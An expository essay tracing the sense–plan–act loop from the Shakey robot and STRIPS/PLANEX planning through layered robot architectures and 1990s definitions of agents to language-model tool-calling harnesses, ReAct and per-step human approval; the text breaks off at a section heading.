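# The sense–plan–act loop and sustained autonomy as the definition of an AI agent

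## Where the sense–plan–act loop comes from

Many definitions describe an AI agent as a system that senses its surroundings, plans, acts, and then repeats the cycle. They commonly add that it does this without a person approving each step. MLflow's *What Is an AI Agent?*, a 2026 guide from an open-source software project, is typical. It describes agents as perceiving their environment, reasoning about goals and executing multi-step tasks "without step-by-step human guidance", and calls this independence "the key distinction".

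The cycle in the first half of the definition is the sense–plan–act loop, which comes from robotics. Engineers built it into a mobile robot in the late 1960s, argued over it for two decades and then largely abandoned the design of that name, though the phrase remained in use.

### Shakey, STRIPS and PLANEX

The robot was Shakey, which a team at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, developed between 1966 and 1972. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the team's original aim, which was to develop techniques "enabling an automaton to function independently in realistic environments". *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) describes the machine as an electronics rack on wheels with sensors on top. It had no arm, so it moved things by pushing them. It operated in half a dozen rooms with large painted blocks, and a radio link connected it to a mainframe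 computer.

Shakey illustrates the basic terms. Its environment was everything it could sense and change, which meant the rooms with their doors and boxes. Sensing meant taking a television picture, reading a range finder or registering a bump on a touch sensor, and turning the result into entries in a world model. The world model was a list of logical statements that recorded such things as where the robot stood and which doorways were clear. It held 170 statements at the start of the later experiments. Planning meant working out, from the world model and a goal, which actions to take and in what order. Acting meant turning the wheels, which could also move a box. A loop is closed if the effects of an action come back as input and can change the next action. A robot that photographs a room once, computes a route and then drives it without sensing again runs an open loop.

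The planner was a program called STRIPS. It described each action in three parts: the preconditions that must be true, the statements the action removes from the world model, and the statements it adds. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) illustrated how it worked with a small example in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*. The robot is in one room, a box is in the next, and the goal is to have a box in the robot's room. STRIPS cannot prove that the goal already holds, so it looks for an action that would achieve it and finds pushing the box through the door. For that, the robot must be in the room with the box. This precondition becomes a new goal, which going through the door would achieve. The robot can already do that, so the complete plan is to go through the door and then push the box back through it.

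A second program, PLANEX, carried out the plan. For a plan of n actions, it used a series of sets of statements, K₁ to Kₙ₊₁. The last set, Kₙ₊₁, contained the statements that proved the goal. Each earlier set Kᵢ contained the statements that proved the preconditions of action i, plus everything in Kᵢ₊₁ that action i did not bring about. If every statement in Kᵢ was true, the plan should work from action i onwards. After each action, PLANEX checked the sets backwards from Kₙ₊₁ until it found one whose statements were all true in the current world model. If that was Kₙ₊₁, the task was finished. If it was an earlier Kᵢ, the robot performed action i. If there was no such set, PLANEX called STRIPS for a new plan.

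*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) works through an example in which the world model is wrong in three places. The task is to push three boxes together. The model places boxes 1 and 2 apart in the robot's room and box 3 in the next room. In fact, box 1 is already beside box 2, a box missing from the model is in the way, and the door between the rooms is shut, though the model lists it as open. STRIPS produces six actions: go to box 1, push it to box 2, go to the next room, go to box 3, push it back through the door, and push it to box 2.

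The robot sets off for box 1 and bumps into the unlisted box. It backs away, photographs the obstacle and adds it to the world model. PLANEX finds that the conditions for the first action still hold, so the robot tries again by another route. It arrives where box 1 should be and touches nothing. A second photograph gives the true position of box 1, and the model now shows boxes 1 and 2 side by side. PLANEX therefore skips the second action and sends the robot next door, but the robot finds the door shut. Once the model is corrected, no part of the plan can go ahead, so PLANEX calls STRIPS, which finds a detour through a third room to box 3 and back with the box. When box 3 is in the first room, PLANEX returns to the original plan, and only the last push remains.

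Fikes presented this as an anticipated scenario, but the SRI team later carried out and filmed a similar task, and Nilsson reprinted the description of it. A person typed an English sentence telling Shakey to block a certain doorway with a certain box. The experimenters would then place an extra box in front of a door on the route, and the software had to detect it, add it to the model and find another way round. After the sentence was typed, the design required no further human decisions. PLANEX called each action and checked each result.

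This checking was a compromise. Fikes and colleagues noted that many execution problems would disappear if the system made a new plan after every action, but they ruled that out because it would take too much computation.

### Sense–plan–act as a robot architecture

By the mid-1980s roboticists had in mind a specific way of dividing up a robot's software, not just a loop. Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* describes a sensing system that turns raw readings into a world model, a planner that takes the model and a goal and generates a plan, and an executor that carries out the plan. Control flows one way, from sensors to model to plan to motors. Researchers found execution uninteresting because it is much like running a computer program, so until about 1985 they worked almost exclusively on planning and world modelling.

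This scheme fails in two ways when the surroundings change. The world may change during planning, so that the finished plan no longer fits. Also, when an action has an unexpected result, the executor still carries out the remaining actions, which were planned for a different situation. Gat calls the symptom "running researcher syndrome", because someone has to chase the robot to press the emergency stop after it takes a wrong turn. In both cases, the cause is stored information that does not match the world, either a record of how the world was or a prediction of how it should be later in the plan.

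Shakey does not fit this description well. PLANEX was meant to relay information about the results of actions back to the plan, and *Teleo-Reactive Programs and the Triple-Tower Architecture* (Nilsson, 2001) classes Shakey as an early example of the three-level designs that other roboticists later adopted. Notes on robot architectures from Brown University call the planning-first scheme "a bit of a caricature", although it did dominate the early years.

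A better criticism of Shakey is that its builders simplified its surroundings. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, pointed out that the rooms were bare and carefully lit, that the blocks had different colours on different faces so that their edges showed, and that almost nothing moved. In some experiments a "gremlin" secretly shifted a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours, and the robot would register the change later, if at all. Even so, Shakey was extremely slow. Unlike Gat, Brooks attributed the delay to perception and building the model, which took most of the computing, while planning took relatively little. Dependence on a model also caused trouble outdoors. In the early 1980s the US Defense Department's research agency sponsored a self-driving land vehicle, and the first attempts built a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and planned a path along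 it. They failed because they could not produce an accurate enough model.

### Brooks's objection and the layered designs

Brooks, who worked at MIT, had already proposed an alternative. He wanted cheap robots that could wander around "human-inhabited space with no human intervention, advice, or control" and survive for weeks or months. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divides the software by behaviour instead of by function. The lowest layer avoids objects, the next wanders about, and the one above that heads for distant places that look reachable. Each layer links sensing to action without waiting for a complete model of the world. To avoid objects, for example, the robot treats each point its sonar detects as the source of a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance, then adds up the forces and moves accordingly. There is no central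 plan. A higher layer takes over by replacing the signals inside a lower one; otherwise, the lower layer keeps running. Brooks called this the subsumption architecture.

He did not reject planning and world models outright. His eight levels of competence include planning routes and, at a higher level, planning changes to the world, though these were more aims than achievements. In a later passage, which the historical study *Intelligence without Representation* quotes, he called it "invalid" to read him as wanting no representation at all. He accepted partial models but rejected the complete, objective model that earlier robots had relied on.

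In Gat's account, early subsumption robots sped around the laboratory while robots of the older kind were still computing their plans. Then progress stalled. There is no record of the most ambitious subsumption robot, Herbert, whose task was to collect soda cans from offices, ever completing the whole task flawlessly. Memory matters, according to Gat, partly because sonar sometimes bounces off a smooth wall at an angle and returns no useful echo, so the wall seems to vanish. A robot that retains the previous reading can infer that the wall is probably still there, but one without memory may hit it. Engineers who tried subsumption also reported that the upper layers interfered with the internal workings of the lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could force them to redesign everything.

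Around the start of the 1990s, at least three groups arrived more or less independently at a combination of the two approaches, with three parts that run at the same time but at different speeds. A controller runs a fast feedback loop between sensors and motors and stores almost nothing. A sequencer selects the controller's next behaviour and keeps a record of what has happened so far. A deliberator handles slow search and planning. The robot can therefore keep avoiding walls while the deliberator is still working on a plan. Gat adds that, because no routine on a real robot always succeeds, engineers should write controller routines that always detect their own failure, so that another layer can recover.

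Gat's robot Alfred shows the parts working together. In a 1993 contest, it had to deliver coffee in a maze with an accurate map but no information about its location. The controller followed walls, the sequencer recorded each turn, and the deliberator compared the series of turns with the map until only one location matched, then planned a path. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although it had no sensor for coffeepots, so someone had to tell it when one was near.

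Brooks thought hybrids of this sort only put off the limits of the reasoning system a little longer. Gat's conclusion seems sounder. Planning had turned out to be insufficient for acting well in the world, but that does not make it unnecessary, and the layered robots did reliable work that neither of the purer designs had managed.

### The description that survived

"Sense–plan–act" can thus mean a robot architecture with one world model, one planner and one executor in a row, which engineers have largely abandoned. It can also describe any system that takes in information, chooses an action, carries it out and takes in the result. A subsumption robot fits this broader description if "plan" covers any way of choosing what to do next. The broader sense has lasted, and the textbook *Introduction to AI Robotics* (Murphy, 2019) still uses sense, plan and act as the primitives of an agent, with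 "learn" as a fourth, and distinguishes architectures by how they arrange them.

People who write about AI agents today nearly always mean the general description, not the old architecture. The failure of that architecture shows that the description must include observation after each action. Agent Engineering's *The Sense-Think-Act Loop*, a guide to current agent software, requires this step. Without it, developers have only "a one-way sequence", which was Gat's complaint about the robots of the early 1980s.

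The description also spread from robots to software. *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni's reply to Brooks, argued that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and cheaper to experiment in. They also often give a program more time to plan. Gat had remarked that a planner could work directly inside the feedback loop if the surroundings changed slowly enough or the planner were fast enough, a condition that robots in realistic settings never met. A folder of files, by contrast, usually stays the same while a program computes. That helps to explain why a software agent can choose its next action anew on every pass, which is close to what the Shakey team had ruled out because it took too much computation.

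### Language models and the software around them

Most of today's agents use a language model to choose their actions. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues a given text a small piece at a time. Developers train it further so that it responds usefully to questions and instructions. On its own, it can only produce text.

The context window is the amount of text the model can process at once, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents or results. A model does not normally learn permanently during a task, so any information it needs about the state of the work has to be in the context window. A language-model agent uses this text much as Shakey used its list of logical statements, and the text can go out of date in the same way.

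A tool call is the model's request for other software to do something, such as run a search, change a file or issue a refund. The model writes the request in an agreed format but does not carry it out.

The harness, the software around the model, carries out the model's tool calls. It reads each call, has the right program execute it, puts the result into the context window and runs the model again. Among Shakey's programs, PLANEX is the most similar to a harness, although a harness doesn't have to check whether a plan is still valid, as PLANEX did. Since the model's tool calls reach the environment only through the harness, developers can also program the harness to stop before an action and wait for a person to approve it.

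## Definitions of an agent built on the loop

A definition that requires only input and output would count every computer program as an agent. In the 1990s, researchers proposed a series of definitions that add conditions to the sense–plan–act loop. The definitions below are ordered roughly from least to most strict, but a stricter definition does not always include all the conditions of a looser one, because the researchers had different kinds of systems in mind.

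### Perceiving and acting

Russell and Norvig (1995) give the most permissive definition in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence. They count as an agent anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment" through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as a person's hands or a robot's motors. For software, sensing and acting can both consist of handling strings of bits. What the agent perceives at one moment is a percept, and everything it has perceived so far is its percept sequence.

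The next action can depend on anything in the percept sequence, but not on anything the agent has not perceived. Its behaviour is therefore a function from percept histories to actions. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on the textbook, writes this agent function as:

f : P* → A

Here P is the set of percepts the system can receive, P* is the set of all sequences of percepts, and A is the set of actions it can take. The function assigns an action to every sequence. If the system has received p₁, p₂ and p₃, in that order, its next action is f(p₁, p₂, p₃).

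In a later edition of the textbook, the same chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, uses a vacuum cleaner as its example. The cleaner's world has two squares, A and B. It perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. One possible agent function assigns "move right" to the sequence [A, clean], "suck" to [A, dirty], "move left" to [B, clean] and "suck" to [B, dirty]. It also assigns actions to longer sequences, such as "suck" to [A, clean] followed by [A, dirty]. With four possible percepts, a table of all sequences up to ten steps long has about 1.4 million rows.

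Yet one short rule produces the whole table: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise, move to the other square. A rule like this, running on a machine, is an agent program. An engineer builds the program. The function describes the program's behaviour from outside, so an observer could in principle work it out by trying every percept sequence and recording the actions, without seeing the program. Russell and Norvig estimate that the table for an agent that only plays chess would have about 35¹⁰⁰ entries, so nobody could build the agent by storing its table.

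This definition excludes almost nothing. Even a clock counts, although Russell and Norvig call it "degenerate" because its percept sequence is empty. Franklin and Graesser's 1996 workshop paper, *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, pointed out that the result depends on what counts as the environment. If the environment is whatever supplies the input and receives the output, every program is an agent. The definition also doesn't require independence from human control. A person's instruction is just another percept, so a system that waits for orders at every step is as much an agent as one that never receives any.

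The agent function covers only half of the loop, since it does not describe what an action does to the environment. Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a different textbook, supplies the other half. Let S be the set of states the environment can be in. In the simplest version the agent perceives these states directly, so its function is action : S* → A. A second function describes the environment:

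env : S × A → ℘(S)

The function env takes the current state and the agent's action and returns the set of states that could result (℘(S) means the set of all subsets of S). A run of the loop is a history of alternating states and actions: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, … Each action aᵤ must be the one that the agent's function assigns to the states so far, s₀ to sᵤ. Each new state sᵤ₊₁ must be in env(sᵤ, aᵤ).

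Wooldridge's example is a thermostat, which turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when the temperature is acceptable. It ignores all earlier states, which makes it a "purely reactive" agent. The room may stay cold even with the heating on if someone has left the door open. The thermostat then senses the cold again and keeps the heating on, which closes the loop.

### Reasoning and goals

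Hayes-Roth (1993), in *An Architecture for Adaptive Intelligent Systems*, required reasoning between sensing and acting. She wrote that intelligent agents "continuously perform three functions": they perceive changing conditions, act to affect them, and reason to interpret what they perceive, solve problems, draw inferences and determine actions.

In Guardian, her experimental system for monitoring simulated intensive-care patients, reasoning can change what the system senses next as well as what it does. An intensive-care monitor may have to handle 100 variables that sensors measure several times a second. In one episode, Guardian starts with a priority-5 plan to keep its own plans up to date and a priority-3 plan to monitor all the patient's data. When it detects abnormally low blood pressure, it adds a priority-3 plan to respond quickly and lowers general monitoring to priority 1. As a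 result, its perception system filters the incoming data more severely.

The word "continuously" excludes a program that runs once when someone calls it. The limits of the reasoning condition are less clear. Hayes-Roth allowed that perception may sometimes drive action directly, and she meant the definition to cover agents with "extremely limited and stereotyped behavior". A thermostat meets the reasoning condition if comparing a temperature with a setting counts as reasoning.

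*Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (Maes, 1994) defines an agent as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment. The goals can be states to reach, a reward to maximise or internal needs to keep within bounds. Maes's 1995 article, *Artificial life meets entertainment*, gives much the same definition but adds that agents act autonomously and that their goals or tasks are those "for which they are designed". Russell and Norvig, by contrast, place the goal outside the agent, in a performance measure that an observer uses to judge how well the agent does. The agent need not represent this measure.

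Maes contrasted agents with the "closed" systems of traditional AI, which interact with the world only through a human operator. The operator notices a problem, describes it in symbols the system can process, receives a symbolic answer and carries it out. The system is active only when an operator poses a problem. In her account, an agent has its own sensors and actuators and must work out for itself which problem to deal with next.

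A definition based only on goals excludes very little. In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) define an agent as an object together with a goal, which may be someone else's. They accept that a cup is therefore an agent while it holds somebody's coffee or serves as a paperweight, and only an object when it serves no purpose. An agent in this sense does not have to perceive anything. They reserve "autonomous agent" for a system that generates its own goals from motivations, such as a factory robot that normally fits tyres to cars but replaces that goal with recharging when its power runs low.

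### Autonomy

The condition that matters most for today's definitions appears in Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a survey article. They described a "weak notion" of agency with four properties:

- autonomy: the agent operates "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language;
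- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in time;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals and does not only respond.

They credited the account of autonomy to Cristiano Castelfranchi. Its first half requires that others not intervene, but doesn't specify for how long or for how many steps. Its second half concerns who decides what the agent does. Wooldridge explained this by a comparison with object-oriented programming, quoting the slogan "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." In object-oriented programming, a program consists of "objects" that bundle data with procedures. Once an object's procedure is public, the object has no control over when other objects run it. An agent instead receives a request and decides for itself whether to carry it out.

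Wooldridge reported a general consensus that autonomy is central to agency and little agreement on anything else. But in another survey, *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, Wooldridge and Jennings had called autonomous, rational action a weak criterion because even a transistor, an electronic switch, meets it. They treated autonomy as necessary but far from sufficient.

Writers also used "autonomous" in different senses. For Russell and Norvig, a system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. In a footnote they acknowledged that the word had also come to mean something like "not under the immediate control of a human", but they chose what they called a stronger sense. They illustrated it with the dung beetle, which plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle carries on and goes through the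 motions of plugging the nest without it. Nobody directs the beetle, but it relies on an assumption that evolution built in. By the same standard, a chess program that looks up every move in a finished table has no autonomy, however long it plays without help. A system that learned from experience could have a good deal of autonomy, even if a person approved each of its actions.

Real systems can be autonomous in one of these senses but not another, so calling an agent autonomous is incomplete unless the writer says what it is independent of. It may be independent of people's interventions, of its designer's assumptions or, for Luck and d'Inverno, of other people's goals. Definitions that mention step-by-step human guidance use the first meaning.

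### Persistence and effects on later sensing

Definitions began to require persistence at about the same time. Smith, Cypher and Spohrer, who developed a programming system called KidSim at Apple, defined an agent in 1994 as "a persistent software entity dedicated to a specific purpose". They used persistence to distinguish agents from subroutines, the parts of a program that run when another part calls them. Franklin and Graesser called this requirement "new and important", although Hayes-Roth's "continuously" had already implied something similar.

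Franklin and Graesser looked for what people, animals, mobile robots and software agents have in common. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursuing its own agenda and affecting what it senses later. The agenda may come from evolution or a designer.

A payroll program could be described as sensing the world through its input and acting on it through its output, but it fails two of these conditions. The payments it calculates do not normally affect what it senses later, and it does not act over time, because it "runs once and then goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. While discussing another definition, Franklin and Graesser wondered about a payroll program that called itself on a certain day each month. Under their own definition, such a program would come closer to meeting the second condition but not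 the first.

An ordinary spell checker is not an agent, for the same reasons. One that watched a person typing and corrected mistakes as they appeared "might well be" an autonomous agent, in their view. The task is the same, so the difference lies in how the program is connected to its surroundings. The surroundings also matter, since a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in a room without light.

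Just before their formal definition, Franklin and Graesser wrote that none of their examples needs anyone else to supply its input, or "to interpret and use its output". The formal definition does not repeat this condition, but they evidently regarded it as part of the same idea. It excludes any system that can reach the world only through an operator, like the closed systems that Maes described.

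Autonomy does not exclude all dependence on people. Franklin and Graesser imagined an agent whose only drive is to do what George tells it, so it always consults him before acting. They argued that it is still autonomous because its own drive leads it to ask and then obey, but they admitted that it lies on the "fuzzy boundary" of their notion and "seems quite useless". The example is easiest to reconcile with the condition about input if George counts as part of the environment, so that the agent gets his instruction much as it might read a file.

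Outside limits on an agent's actions do not remove its autonomy either. Franklin and Graesser discussed Sumpy, a program that maintains files on a Unix computer and consists of several smaller agents. One of these wanders through the file system, and another, which compresses files, can suppress the wanderer's actions. They compared the wanderer to a person in jail, who has lost some freedom of movement but is still autonomous.

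### Flexible action and the thermostat

*A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) gave the strictest of these definitions, requiring an agent to be situated in an environment, autonomous and flexible. A situated agent receives sensory input from its environment and can change it. Autonomy again means acting without direct human intervention, with control over actions and internal state. Flexibility has three parts, all from the 1995 list: responding in time to changes, taking the initiative towards goals, and interacting with other agents or people where appropriate.

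They gave examples of systems that do not meet their definition. MYCIN, an expert system that advised physicians on treating blood infections, was not situated, because it got its facts from a user, who acted as a "middle man", and gave advice without acting on anything. A thermostat and xbiff, a Unix background program that displays an icon when email arrives, are situated and autonomous but not flexible. The same passage puts nuclear reactor control systems in this group, so a system can be complex and still not be flexible.

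Jennings and colleagues did not specify which part of flexibility the thermostat lacks. It responds to changes in temperature, so it must fall short on initiative and social interaction. Wooldridge explained more fully why flexibility is hard to achieve. It is easy to write a procedure that pursues a goal if its assumptions stay true while it runs, and fairly easy to build a system that only reacts. It is harder to combine the two, so that the system sticks to a goal long enough to achieve it but drops a plan that can no longer work. Robots that followed a finished plan regardless of events had failed at this. A thermostat never has to strike this balance because it has one fixed response to each of two conditions.

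Franklin and Graesser knowingly accepted the thermostat as an agent. It senses the temperature, turns the heating on and off over a long period, serves its designer's goal and changes the temperature it senses next. They remarked that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes" and that their class was no doubt too large to be useful as it stood. They wanted the broadest class that still excludes ordinary programs, and expected others to add conditions to define narrower groups, such as agents that learn or move between machines.

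Jennings and colleagues wanted to identify a new way of building software. They believed that its power came from combining all the properties in one entity, and that this combination distinguished agents from expert systems, distributed systems and object-oriented programs. A definition that included every thermostat would not have served that purpose. The two groups agree about what a thermostat does but disagree about which systems should be called agents.

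Wooldridge's own writing supports this reading. In his textbook chapter, an agent only has to be situated and autonomous, so the thermostat and xbiff both qualify. An *intelligent* agent must also be flexible, and neither device is. He and his co-authors excluded both devices as agents in 1998, but he describes them the same way in the chapter.

### The hard cases compared

The table applies each definition to five cases. Verdicts in plain type come directly from the authors or from material based on their work. Those in italics are inferences from the definition's wording.

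| Definition | Thermostat | Payroll program | Spell checker run on request | Mail daemon (xbiff) | MYCIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes | *Yes* | *Yes* | *Yes* | *Yes* |
| Hayes-Roth | *Depends on what counts as reasoning* | *No* | *No* | *Depends on what counts as reasoning* | *No* |
| Maes | *Doubtful* | *Doubtful* | *Doubtful* | *Doubtful* | *No* |
| Wooldridge and Jennings | *No* | *No* | *No* | *No* | *No* |
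| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | No | No | *Doubtful* | *No* |
| Wooldridge | Yes, but not intelligent | No | *No* | Yes, but not intelligent | No |
| Jennings and colleagues | No | *No* | *No* | No | No |

The doubts in Maes's row come from the phrase "complex, dynamic environment", which has no clear threshold. A room with a heater is dynamic but hardly complex. Franklin and Graesser were unsure whether her definition excludes even a payroll program.

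The mail daemon is a harder test of Franklin and Graesser's definition than the thermostat. It runs continuously and doesn't need anyone to give it input, but changing an icon does nothing to the mailbox it watches. The change affects what the daemon senses later only if the user notices the icon and reads the mail. Whether the daemon's actions affect its later sensing therefore depends on whether an effect that requires a person's response counts.

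MYCIN raises a similar question, and only Russell and Norvig count a system like it as an agent. Their list of agent types includes a medical diagnosis system whose percepts are symptoms, findings and the patient's answers, and whose actions are questions, tests and treatments. They anticipated the objection that a keyboard and a screen are not a real environment, and replied that the complexity of the relationship between behaviour, percepts and goals matters more than whether the environment is artificial. This reasonably answers the objection about keyboards, but not the objection that a physician stood between MYCIN and the patient. The physician chose which facts to enter and decided what to do with the advice. This was much more than approving an agent's actions, because MYCIN had no other access to the patient.

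Most of the definitions exclude the payroll program and the spell checker, essentially because each runs when someone calls it and stops when it finishes. The ability to keep acting after the first action separates agents from these programs more reliably than reasoning does, since a payroll program may perform far more elaborate calculations than a thermostat.

### A tool for analysis

Russell and Norvig would not have been troubled that their definition covers so many systems. They offered the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems" and did not mean it to sort everything that exists into two classes. The later edition gives the example of a pocket calculator, which could be treated as an agent that chooses to display "4" after receiving the percepts "2 + 2 =", though this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. In their view, AI deals with the more interesting systems,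 which have substantial computing resources and face nontrivial decisions.

Yoav Shoham made the same point about a light switch, in a passage that Wooldridge and Jennings quote. One can coherently describe the switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that someone wants it to, but the description is pointless because people already have a simpler, mechanical one that predicts everything the switch does. With a complicated computer system, the mechanical description may be too long to use, which makes it worthwhile to talk of goals and beliefs. Hallgren (2026), in *taxonomy of agents*, takes up this approach and treats attributing agency as a way to compress a description, which people choose because it predicts well in a given context.

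Franklin and Graesser quoted Russell and Norvig with approval but still proposed a definition, "knowing full well that it must fail around the edges". The two positions are compatible because, if we call something an agent in order to predict what it will do, some features are still more useful for that than others. An observer should expect very different behavior from a system depending on whether it keeps acting after its first output and whether its actions change its later input, and calling it an agent adds nothing to those facts.

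*Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework for …* (2025) argues that describing a system as an agent can mislead even when it is convenient, because the description may hide the underlying computation, particularly in large language models. Researchers can keep several definitions apart in their own work, but *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted* (2025) warns that their disagreements spread to public perceptions and even to policy, and that companies now publish differing definitions. A reader who meets the word in a product description or a regulation usually cannot tell which definition its author had in mind.

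## How a language model runs the loop

Companies define "agent" differently but build their agents around much the same loop. A basic harness to run it takes only a few lines of code.

### From text to action

A developer starts by describing each tool, including its name, what it does and what information it needs. A refund tool, for example, might need a payment number and an amount. The harness puts these descriptions into the context window along with the user's request. The model then produces ordinary text, a tool call or both. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in its guide *How tool use works* that the model never receives the code behind a tool, only the description and the result.

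*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model first outputs some reasoning and a call for a command that displays the file. The harness runs the command, appends the call and the file's contents to the existing text, and runs the model again on all of it. The model is still only continuing a text, but the text now includes the result of its last action, which closes the loop.

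### A harness in fifteen lines

The pseudocode below is a simplified harness. The labels on the right show which part of the sense–plan–act loop each line belongs to.

```
 1  history = [instructions, tool descriptions, goal]   # sense
 2  repeat up to max_steps times:                       # (repeats the loop)
 3      output = model(history)                         # plan
 4      add output to history                           # plan
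 5      if output contains no tool call:                # plan
 6          return output                               # act
 7      call = the tool call in output                  # act
 8      if the rules forbid call:                       # act
 9          result = "refused by a rule"                # sense
10      else if approval_on and person rejects call:    # act  <- THE SWITCH
11          result = "refused by a person"              # sense
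12      else:                                           # act
13          result = execute(call)                      # act
14      add result to history                           # sense
15  return "stopped at the step limit"                  # (ends the loop)
```

The model runs only in line 3. Line 5 counts as planning because the model ends the task by producing an output without a tool call. The checks in lines 8 and 10 are part of acting because they determine whether the action takes effect. Line 13 is often part of sensing too, because a language-model agent gets most of its information about its environment by calling tools that search or read, much as Shakey had to take a photograph.

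Line 10 switches per-step approval on or off. When `approval_on` is true, the harness waits at every step until a person accepts or rejects the call. When it is false, the harness immediately executes every call that the rules permit. The model and the other fourteen lines stay the same.

Commercial software can also pause the loop for human approval. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a developer marks a tool for cancelling orders with the setting `needsApproval: true`. When the model calls that tool, the harness pauses and saves the state of the run. A person can approve or reject the call much later, and the same run then continues. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide describes how developers can replace the fixed setting with a function that decides whether each call needs approval, so a shop could require it only for large refunds.

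*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, also places approval checkpoints in the harness. In their account, the checkpoints govern how much autonomy an agent has, while the loop makes the system an agent.

A refusal enters the history like any other result, and the run continues. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, Claude then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A rule that blocks one tool may therefore lead the model to try another. Real harnesses also handle several tool calls in one output. Anthropic's can run read-only calls at the same time, but it runs calls that change something one after another.

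### ReAct and training for tool use

The practice of alternating written reasoning with actions goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. They described an agent that chooses each action from its context, which consists of all its observations and actions so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Ordinarily the agent chooses from a set A of actions that affect the environment. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all pieces of language. An item from L, called a "thought", does not affect the environment or return an observation, but it is added to the context and so can influence later choices. The agent might use a thought to break a goal into parts, record progress or note that a search has failed.

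The researchers gave PaLM-540B, a Google language model, a few worked examples in its context window rather than training it for this. In the examples, people had written their thoughts between actions. For questions that required looking things up, the model could search Wikipedia, find a phrase on a page or finish with an answer.

The largest gain came in ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent finds and uses objects in a simulated house. With the best of six sets of examples, ReAct completed 71% of the games. With the thoughts removed from the examples, the same model completed at most 45%, and a system trained on about 100,000 expert demonstrations per type of task completed 37%. Without thoughts, the model lost track of the state of the house. In one game it kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink where there wasn't one. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, ReAct bought a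 fully suitable product in 40% of cases, compared with 30% without thoughts and about 60% for human experts.

These comparisons measure the value of the thoughts, because the version without them also received an observation after every action. The question-answering tests are more informative about the loop itself, since they include a version that reasoned but could not look anything up. ReAct did better than that version at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%) but slightly worse on questions that combined several Wikipedia passages (27.4% against 29.4%). Yao and colleagues examined a sample of wrong answers to the multi-passage questions and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without lookup and none of ReAct's. However, ReAct made more reasoning errors and often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

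*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that ReAct succeeds because it mixes thoughts with actions. It attributes performance in tasks like ALFWorld to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test tasks, and reports that changes as small as using synonyms in the examples could affect the results. This weakens the case that written thoughts made the model a better planner, but ReAct is still useful as a design for a harness. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a "canonical control loop" for agents that rely on prompting.

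Developers now train models to use tools, so the models depend much less on worked examples. Anthropic has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tools for tasks such as editing files. Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, and recovers from errors better when using them. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent improvement in agents to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts tasks whose results a program can check and training reinforces what succeeds. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, ReTool, which uses the outcomes of tasks to teach a model when and how to run code while it reasons.

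Yao and colleagues had early evidence that training would help. They trained a small version of PaLM on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, and it outperformed every prompting method they tried on a version about eight times as large. The alternation they introduced between reasoning and acting is also still in use. In Bolin's example, the model produces reasoning before its tool call.

### "Tools in a loop to achieve a goal"

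As developers settled on this design, a short definition of a large language model (LLM) agent became popular among them. Willison (2025) gave it in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Willison, a software developer, had long avoided the word "agent" because people used it to mean different things. He had once collected 211 definitions on Twitter, which a language model sorted into 13 groups. He adopted this one mainly because jargon helps only if speaker and listener share a meaning, and he thought that people who build software with language models now largely shared this one.

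Willison explained that "tools in a loop" describes what harnesses do. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* had already described agents in nearly the same terms. He included "to achieve a goal" to indicate that the loop has a stopping condition. He considered adding "set by a user" but left it out because another language model sometimes sets the goal. He also left out memory because the earlier steps in the conversation already provide it for the task at hand.

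The definition does not mention autonomy or approval, so a system that runs the pseudocode above qualifies as an agent whether line 10 is on or off. Willison associated "excitable use of the word 'autonomous'" with people outside the technical field, and one has to ask them what they mean.

### A duplicate charge, step by step

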